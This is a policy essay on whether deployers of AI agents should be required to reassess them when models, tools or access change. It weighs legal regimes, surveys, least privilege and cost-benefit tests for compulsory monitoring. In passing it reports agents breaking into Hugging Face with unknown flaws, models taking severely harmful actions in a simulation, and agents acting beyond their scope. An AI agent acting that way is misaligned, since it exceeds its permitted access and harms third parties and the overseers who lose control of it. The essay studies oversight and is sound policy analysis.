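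Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs capability thresholds with levels of protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", with early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Earlier versions of both policies were unusually specific about when to retest. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's figures that year were a fourfold increase and six months. Either rule would often have led to a new test between releases, but neither was designed to detect tools added by customers.

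### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, was Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model in cyber security.

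The stronger controls came 25 days before the designation. A rule that waits for proof of a capability would have left the ordinary controls in place during that time. A rule that applies when a developer "cannot rule out" a capability puts the burden on the developer to show that the model is safe enough. This suits tests that can reveal a capability but can't prove its absence. The drawback is that a developer will sometimes restrict a model that never had the capability. Anthropic accepted that risk in May 2025, when it applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it.

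OpenAI began giving Astra to selected organisations on 3 September despite the designation, with wider access to follow. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A measured capability therefore determined who could use which version of the model. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the process and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

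The sequence also shows that a policy can lag behind events. In July, weeks before the first statement about Astra, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. Those agents ran on other models, so the attack didn't prove that Astra was Critical, but it was evidence about what OpenAI's models could do. That evidence came from an incident rather than a scheduled test.

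A designation like this gives deployers useful information for free. The retailer could adopt a rule to reassess its agent whenever its supplier moves a model to a higher level, though OpenAI's framework does not require it to.

### How far the policies bind their authors

A company can rewrite its own policy, and Anthropic did so in 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 24 February, dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the old pledge mattered most when pausing would hurt the company most, which is during a close race.

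OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's.

The law now makes these policies somewhat more binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so breaking a promise that was originally voluntary can now be a violation. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the Code, signatories record how and why they changed their framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. A developer can still weaken its policy under either regime, but it must disclose the change.

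### A deployer that adds tools

The retailer's June code tool is a test case for whether any of these duties apply to the retailer. The developer of the April model may have evaluated it thoroughly under Article 55 and its own policy. But nobody evaluated the model together with the retailer's code tool, shared drive and billing agent.

Under the AI Act, the retailer doesn't have to do so either. According to the European Commission's guidance, a system's evolution has, in principle, no legal implications unless the system is high-risk. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. An agent that talks directly to customers is not in that group, but the only requirement it faces may be one of transparency, such as telling them that they are talking to a machine.

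Adding a tool also does not make the retailer a model developer. Under the test described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a model can become responsible for it as a new model if the modification uses a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 10²⁵ operations, and connecting a code tool uses no training compute. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has explored measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed, which would track capability better than compute does. But that approach also applies to changes to the model itself, and the retailer changed only the system around it.

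The rules are different for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a deployer the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose. The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The retailer would need much the same things to test its agent properly.

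Basing the trigger on purpose can produce odd results. If the retailer asked its support agent to rank job applicants, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system once those rules apply, even if the agent's tools and model stayed the same. Yet giving the agent the means to copy the customer database would not change the retailer's duties under the AI Act. Lawmakers chose purpose because a company can usually state what a system is for, and because an unfair hiring system does harm without any new capability. But purpose is a poor guide to an agent's security risk, which depends more on what the agent can access.

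The idea of an intended purpose is also hard to apply to agents. Schnurr describes a general-purpose system that gains planning and external tools, is connected to a company's information systems, and begins to contribute to high-risk tasks although nobody deployed it for them. He concludes that the rule on changed purposes is "not well-suited" to such a case, because the new purpose comes from the system's own behaviour and nobody made a decision to which the law could apply. A general-purpose system also has no original conformity assessment to compare the change with.

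The claim that a gap remains is therefore right for most agents but only partly right for high-risk ones. Two existing duties narrow the gap. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build systems on them enough up-to-date information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If the retailer assembled its own agent, it can probably claim this information as the system's provider. If it bought the agent ready-made, the information goes to the vendor, and the retailer has to ask for it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The retailer would have learned something about the April upgrade from this information, but nothing about what happened in June.

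The other duty comes from Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation. It requires organisations to secure personal data in proportion to the risk, including, where appropriate, by regularly testing their security measures. A retailer that gave its agent a code tool that could reach its customer database, and never tested the two together, would struggle to show that it had complied. This duty already applies to deployers, whatever their agents are for. It covers only personal data, so it would not require the retailer to check whether the agent can issue false refunds or break into a supplier's website.

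## The case for and against compulsion

If the retailer's agent leaks the customer database, customers suffer much of the harm, but the retailer decides how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose a year's monitoring costs $10,000 and prevents an average of $16,000 in losses, of which the retailer would have borne only $4,000. A retailer that considers only its own finances will not monitor, although monitoring would leave it and its customers $6,000 better off overall. Economists call a cost to outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason for compulsory safety rules. Several victims of the 2026 incidents were in the customers' position. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its tests, and the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had presumably never agreed to the assistant's involvement.

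Opponents can answer that liability deals with harm to outsiders more neatly. If the retailer had to compensate its customers in full, it would look for the cheapest way to avoid their losses, which might not be monitoring. But customers can claim only if somebody can trace the harm to the agent. In a survey published in Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. A small company may also go bankrupt before it pays. Compulsory logs and insurance would ease both problems without capability tests, so harm to outsiders is a good argument for some mandatory control, but not necessarily for monitoring new capabilities.

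### Approvals that go out of date

An approval describes an agent on the day it was assessed, but other people continue to rely on it afterwards. In September, a customer, an insurer or a new security manager at the retailer could not have known that the January approval covered an older model without a code tool. Models change quickly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17 per cent adoption within a month of its release, while many teams kept older models running alongside newer ones. Datadog sells monitoring software, and its customers may not be typical. A company using several models has approvals that go out of date at different times, and compulsory reassessment would at least give each one an expiry date.

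Reassessment also delays changes that make an agent safer. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. A deployer that had to wait six weeks for permission to upgrade would run the less safe model in the meantime. A rule could let organisations install the new model at once, with reduced access until they finish the assessment. That would suit a support desk, where staff can fill in for the agent, but it would be harder for a hospital that depends on the agent's full access.

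### Competition and voluntary promises

Organisations are most tempted to drop a voluntary check when a competitor is about to get ahead. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly for this reason, and an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, says that AISI's time for testing models before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. Deployers are under pressure too. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 47 per cent of respondents admitted that their companies had at some point bypassed AI governance to meet a deadline (summarised in Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). If a rule binds every competitor, none of them falls behind the others by obeying it.

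The same survey also supports the other side. EY found that 98 per cent of these companies had a formal policy on AI, which means many had broken their own rules. A company that ignores its own policy to meet a deadline may also ignore a regulator's rules if it is unlikely to get caught. National rules also cannot remove pressure from competitors abroad. The competition argument therefore depends on enforcement. If nobody checks compliance, a statute may constrain a company less than a large customer who asks to see the test results.

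### How many organisations monitor their agents

Compulsion would change little if most organisations already monitored their agents well. Most surveys on this come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, EY sells assurance reviews, and OneTrust sells governance software. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports OneTrust's results. The exception among these surveys is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey by the UK's technology department.

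| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Representative sample of UK businesses, August to December 2025 | Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for its risks |
| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, October 2026 | 57% of agents monitored and secured |
| EY, from Neely | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems |
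| OneTrust, from Help Net Security | Organisations, 74% of which used AI across a department or more widely | 47% encouraged agents with controls in place, and another 40% while still developing controls |

The official figure probably understates what users of agents do, because it includes firms that were only considering AI. The vendors' figures could err in either direction, because vendors benefit from alarming results while the executives they survey have a reason to make their own companies sound well prepared. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports that 12.5 per cent of respondents to a survey by Salt Security, a security company, could fully track their agents' actions, which matches Gravitee's one in eight.

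None of these figures measures searches for new capabilities, and ordinary monitoring need not include such a search. The 57 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of agents whose owners look for new capabilities, and the real share may be far lower. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA that shows how common unwanted actions are, but an agent can exceed its scope using capabilities that were already known.

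Gravitee asked similar questions in April and October 2026, before and after the summer's incidents. The share of organisations that felt very prepared for an agent incident fell from 47 to 29 per cent, but the share of agents monitored rose only from 56 to 57 per cent. If bad publicity were enough to change practice, monitoring should have risen more. Six months is a short time to buy and install new software, though, so the next survey will be a better test of the voluntary approach.

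Low take-up of a voluntary scheme can also make security look worse than it is. Only 5 per cent of UK businesses hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, yet 24 per cent told DSIT that they had controls in all five areas it covers. Many firms evidently take precautions without paying for certification, though most still lack the full set of controls.

### Least privilege as a substitute

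*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI's capabilities have grown faster than the ability to detect a loss of control, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. Anyone who builds a barrier has to make assumptions about the agent it is meant to hold, and OpenAI's assumptions in July were wrong. On this argument, testing what agents can do is part of building the barrier, and an organisation that skips the tests does not know whether its agent is contained.

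The best reply is that organisations can give agents so little access that the assumption hardly matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* draws this lesson from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and argues that the main security question is now what a model can reach and with what permissions. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* adds that organisations need not give agents much power. They can assign agents routine tasks, keep the larger decisions for people, and supervise agents with many of the methods they already use for employees.

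This reply is strong because denying the support agent payment credentials and a network connection protects its owner against many abilities that no tester has thought of. These limits also reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes and from attackers who hijack the agent. For an agent like the January one, the retailer would get more security from keeping its access narrow than from any programme of tests.

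But some jobs need dangerous access. An agent that pays suppliers must be able to move money, and one that repairs servers must be able to change them. Access also tends to grow as users relax sensible limits. In the Understanding AI article, the writer found it tiresome to approve each command from Claude Code and often didn't understand what the agent wanted to do, so he eventually gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

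Goli (2026) points out in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a least-privilege policy does not prove that an agent had least privilege at the time of an incident. To prove it, the retailer has to keep comparing the agent's actual tools and credentials with the approved list. Access is part of capability, so this comparison is a form of capability monitoring. Least privilege can therefore replace many of the tests but not the inventory.

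*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. These experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and a risk framework that includes continuous monitoring tenth, though the risk framework came fourth on value for money. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that would profit from such measures, which they disclose. The ranking is also a small group's opinion about what will work rather than a measurement.

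### Whether anyone could audit the duty

An organisation should be able to tell when it has broken the law, and the term "new capability" makes that difficult. Suppose the support agent could complete four steps of the ten-step export in spring and eight in autumn, and its success rate at writing a convincing fraudulent message has risen from 1 to 30 per cent. The retailer could call these new capabilities or improvements in old ones, and an auditor could disagree in good faith. A duty to find every new ability would be worse, because nobody could show that they had complied.

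Drafters can avoid much of this by requiring companies to search for new abilities without requiring a particular result. Financial auditors work this way, following set procedures without guaranteeing that there is no fraud. A rule could name the abilities to look for, the access the agent must have during the test, the number of attempts and the score that counts as a finding. AIUC's proposals to the Financial Stability Board list suitable evidence for high-risk uses, including test conditions, acceptance criteria, known limitations, retests and expiry dates for exceptions. However, a company can complete the named tests and still miss an ability that isn't on the list.

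Even a clear rule may require a bad test. The Five Eyes agencies doubt that anyone can yet validate an agent's security reliably. If a weak compulsory test finds no new capability, a company may give its agent more access than it would have given an untested one. A rule should therefore forbid companies from treating such a result as proof of safety. But the weakness of current tests is a weaker reason not to test at all, because a test that does find a new capability still provides a useful warning.

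### Too many alerts and too few people

Compulsory monitoring could leave staff with alerts that are nearly all false, since real exports are rare among thousands of ordinary runs. If the law also punished companies for ignoring alerts, security teams might spend their time recording why each one was harmless. OpenAI had alerts weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and still did not stop the tests in time, so requiring more alerts would not obviously have helped.

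However, organisations could meet the duty without live alerts by comparing inventories and running scheduled tests, which produce a short list of findings that one person can read. A rule could also require a named person with the power to stop the agent, because learning of a dangerous ability is of little use if the organisation needs a week to withdraw the agent's credentials. Many organisations lack this power. Only 6 per cent of those in Gravitee's survey could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, and 17.5 per cent of those in the Salt Security survey could interrupt agents automatically.

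Small deployers have a stronger objection to compulsion. According to DSIT, 12 per cent of the smallest UK businesses review the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 21 per cent have a formal plan for responding to incidents. A café owner whose booking agent gets a new model cannot run an elicitation test. If the law required one, the owner would have to give up the agent, buy the cheapest certificate available or break the law.

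A blanket exemption for small firms would be risky, because a business with four employees can give an agent access to thousands of customers' records. It would make more sense to assign the work to whoever can do it. The vendor could test the agent it sells and warn customers before they add risky tools. The small firm would then be responsible only for what it controls, such as keeping the vendor's settings and reporting anything odd. About 44 per cent of the smallest businesses already have an outside cyber security provider, which could compare inventories for many clients at once.

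### Compliance on paper

A duty to monitor agents would resemble PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, in several ways. Contracts require businesses that handle card data to meet the standard, which means logging and monitoring access, testing their security regularly and keeping an inventory of the systems involved.

Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) uses checks made a few months before each company's annual assessment to show whether companies keep their controls working between audits. In 2023, 90.5 per cent of organisations had fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit. Only 60.3 per cent had fully met the one on logging and monitoring, and 47.6 per cent the one on regular testing, the lowest of the twelve requirements. Assessors also found a quarter of the controls under the inventory rule missing. A company can set up encryption and largely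 leave it alone, but somebody has to keep repeating tests, and capability monitoring is mostly repeated work of this kind.

The percentages suggest a sample of only about 63 organisations, so the true figure for testing could easily be ten points higher or lower. But the weakness has lasted. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, reported that 40 per cent of firms met the testing requirement in 2013 and 33 per cent in 2014. Compliance with the whole standard has fluctuated more. Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* cites a figure of 27.9 per cent from Verizon's 2020 report, down 27.5 points from a peak in 2016.

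It is less clear how much security the standard provides. Kerner (2018), in *PCI-DSS Compliance Declining, Verizon Reports*, quotes Verizon's claim that in 14 years it had confirmed no breach at an organisation that was fully compliant at the time. Only 8.4 per cent of organisations with a confirmed card breach had the monitoring requirement in place. An older article in Security Magazine reports that breached organisations were 50 per cent less likely to comply than Verizon's other customers.

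These figures are consistent with monitoring that works, but they are weak evidence for it. An investigator who knows how thieves got in will usually find a control that failed and then call the company non-compliant. Careful companies also tend to do many other things well, so their lower breach rate may have little to do with the standard. Verizon sells assessments and benefits if readers believe in them. Nobody assigned companies to follow the rule or not, as measuring its effect would require.

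Certificates can also mislead. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) describes BuggyCart, an online shop that researchers built with deliberate weaknesses to test six services that scan websites for compliance. The services cost from $250 to $2,995 a year, and most were willing to certify sites with serious faults in their encryption or server settings. Of the real shopping sites the researchers examined, 94 per cent broke at least one rule and 86 per cent had violations that should have disqualified them. A shop that only wants the certificate has no reason to pay for a stricter scanner.

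Opponents of a mandate can fairly predict the same for agents. If the retailer has $10,000 to spend, it might buy a quarterly certificate instead of sealing off the code tool from the shared drive. Supporters can reply that partial compliance may still be better than what companies would do voluntarily, and that EY's survey gives some reason for hope. Of the companies that put their AI deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92 per cent found problems, and Neely says the reviews changed decisions about deployment. But EY sells such reviews, and companies that choose them are probably more willing to act on the results than companies that have to commission them. A mandate could reduce the displacement by letting an organisation replace tests with a hard limit on access, provided it can prove that the limit works.

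### Banks and medicines

Banks work under a more general duty. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply regardless of a model's technology and include factors relevant to AI. The Bank's sessions with chief risk officers about these principles covered ongoing monitoring, among other topics. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at other meetings broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules.

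The firms' approval is weak evidence that the principles prevent losses, because firms usually prefer flexible rules to strict ones. But it shows that regulated companies can work under a broad duty to monitor, at least where supervisors know the firms and can ask questions at any time. A regulator overseeing thousands of shops could not follow each one that closely. Supervisors also seem unsure that the present approach fully covers agents. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. In Gravitee's survey, financial firms had the strongest controls but also the most incidents, with 66 per cent reporting one. They may face more attacks, use agents for riskier work or notice more of what goes wrong.

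A different reason for checking after approval comes from medicines and medical devices, where trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. A million later patients could then include a thousand who suffer it. Regulators can therefore require manufacturers to keep studying some products after they go on sale. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Merck was running that trial to test whether the drug could prevent bowel growths, so the case shows the value of further study but is little evidence of whether compulsion works.

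In medicine, manufacturers run the large studies, while doctors and pharmacists report what they see and small pharmacies are not expected to run trials. This division of labour supports asking model developers to do the difficult tests. The comparison fails for the June code tool, because the deployer added it to the agent, and pharmacists do not normally change the drugs they dispense.

### When monitoring is worth the cost

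A simple test can show where a duty makes sense. Let p be the chance that an agent gains a harmful new capability in a given year, meaning one that would lead to a loss if nobody intervened. Let c be the chance that monitoring catches it and somebody acts in time. Let L be the loss that other controls would not prevent, and K the yearly cost of monitoring. The duty is worth its cost if

p × c × L > K.

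The table applies this to four agents, and all its inputs are illustrative assumptions. The helper answers staff questions from product manuals, and its monitoring is an automated inventory comparison plus about two hours of staff time a year. The payment agent pays suppliers, and its $10,000 covers monthly tests, computing and somebody to read the results.

| | Read-only helper | Helper that can also read customer records and answer customers | Payment agent | Payment agent with a lower payment limit |
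|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a harmful new capability, p | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of catching it in time, c | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Loss other controls would not prevent, L | $5,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected yearly benefit, p × c × L | $30 | $3,000 | $16,000 | $6,000 |
| Yearly cost, K | $200 | $200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worth the cost? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

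"Read-only" is a poor guide to risk, because the two helpers differ only in what they can read and whom they can talk to. The last column shows the effect of least privilege. With a limit of $50,000 a day and three days to notice a problem, the retailer can lose at most $150,000, and the full programme is no longer worth its cost. The limit also has drawbacks: the agent may be unable to pay a large invoice on time, and the retailer may have to test whether the limit holds.

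Nobody knows p for ordinary agents, so it is safer to work out how high p must be for monitoring to pay for itself. For the first payment agent, p must exceed $10,000 ÷ (0.4 × $400,000), which is 6.25 per cent, or about one harmful new capability every 16 years. For the first helper, p must exceed about 13 per cent, which seems unlikely for an agent that can only read manuals. People who disagree about how fast agents gain abilities may still agree about these two cases.

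The mandate could cost more than it saves if many organisations comply half-heartedly. Suppose every organisation pays the $10,000 but only 47.6 per cent do the work properly, as with regular testing for payment cards, and the rest get no benefit. The average benefit then falls from $16,000 to about $7,600, which is less than the cost. This assumption is harsh, since a partly completed test may still find something, but it shows that enforcement matters as much as the choice of agents.

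Low typical losses also weigh against a universal duty. DSIT found that the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and that the figure at the 95th percentile was £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses. Monitoring that prevented a £4,000 breach every year would be worth at most £4,000 a year to the firm. But the survey covers only costs that firms noticed and bore themselves, so it largely omits harm to customers, and it can't measure rare, very large losses well. Typical losses also don't reflect the possibility that thousands of companies using the same model suffer the same failure in one week.

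Passing the test does not by itself justify compulsion, because a mandate does the most good where the total benefit of monitoring exceeds its cost but the owner's share of the benefit does not. If the payment agent's owner would bear the whole $400,000, it already has a reason to monitor, and a law would mainly add paperwork. If it would bear only a quarter, its expected benefit from monitoring is $4,000, and it will probably not spend $10,000.

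### Three ways to write the requirement

A draft rule for all agents might read: "An organisation must keep a capability inventory for every AI agent it runs, compare it with the approved version each month, and test every agent each quarter for a published list of harmful abilities." The major advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide which agents count. It would cover the support agent in both January and September, but it would also require the same quarterly test for an agent that books meeting rooms.

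A draft tiered by access and autonomy would instead read: "An organisation must test an agent each quarter if the agent can move money, run code, change important records or send data outside the organisation without a person approving each action. For every other agent it must compare the inventory with the approved version once a year." This follows Goli's view that an agent able to do serious damage should meet a higher standard of evidence than one that summarises public documents. An organisation could move an agent out of the upper tier by adding an approval step or removing access, so the rule would reward least privilege. However, a tired employee who accepts every request would satisfy the wording of the rule without actually checking the agent's actions.

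The third draft ties reassessment to changes: "An organisation must reassess an agent before giving it a new model, tool, permission or form of memory, and within ten working days of learning that the same model has shown a harmful new capability elsewhere." This concentrates reassessment when abilities are most likely to have changed. The rule would again need to limit how much memory can grow between reviews, and organisations would have a reason to describe a new tool as a minor fix.

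| Draft | Evidence an auditor would ask for | Changes to the support agent that it would miss | Easiest way to comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | A list of agents checked against login records and supplier bills, dated inventory comparisons, and test reports with the set-up and number of attempts | Abilities not on the published list | Run the cheapest test on every agent |
| Tiered | Reasons for each agent's tier, actual permissions read from the systems, failed attempts to break the limits, and the time taken to stop the agent in a drill | The April upgrade, and the June code tool until somebody moves the agent up a tier | Add an approval step that nobody takes seriously |
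| Triggered | A change log checked against suppliers' release notes, the date of each reassessment, and written reasons for calling a change minor | Slow growth of memory, and old abilities that nobody has reported | Classify changes as routine |

AIUC gives an example of evidence about unauthorised refunds that is useful for the tiered draft. An auditor would check the transaction limits, the record of tool calls and the settings that control which tools the agent may use. After an independent test of those limits, the company would record what it fixed and the result of a second test. AIUC leaves the final decision about acceptable risk to the company, so the tester cannot approve the agent on its behalf.

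The three drafts differ greatly in cost. Suppose the retailer runs 30 agents on one model, and three of them have access that puts them in the upper tier. If the full programme costs $10,000 a year per agent, the universal draft costs $300,000 a year. The tiered draft costs $35,400, for three full programmes and 27 inventory checks at $200 each. Under the triggered draft, two model upgrades a year would require 60 reassessments at $1,000 each, for a total of $60,000, and every new tool would add to that. The retailer could save money by testing the shared model once and then checking only what differs between agents.

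Drafters could combine the last two versions to narrow the gaps in the table. The tiered draft would catch the June code tool if new access triggered a review of the agent's tier. A quarterly check of upper-tier agents would limit how long the summer's notes could go unnoticed under the triggered draft. Neither addition would require regular capability tests for the meeting-room agent.

Under any of these rules, companies could still look for an assessor who will pass them, as in the card-scanning market. A regulator could adapt the method in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* and license only assessors who notice planted changes in test agents.
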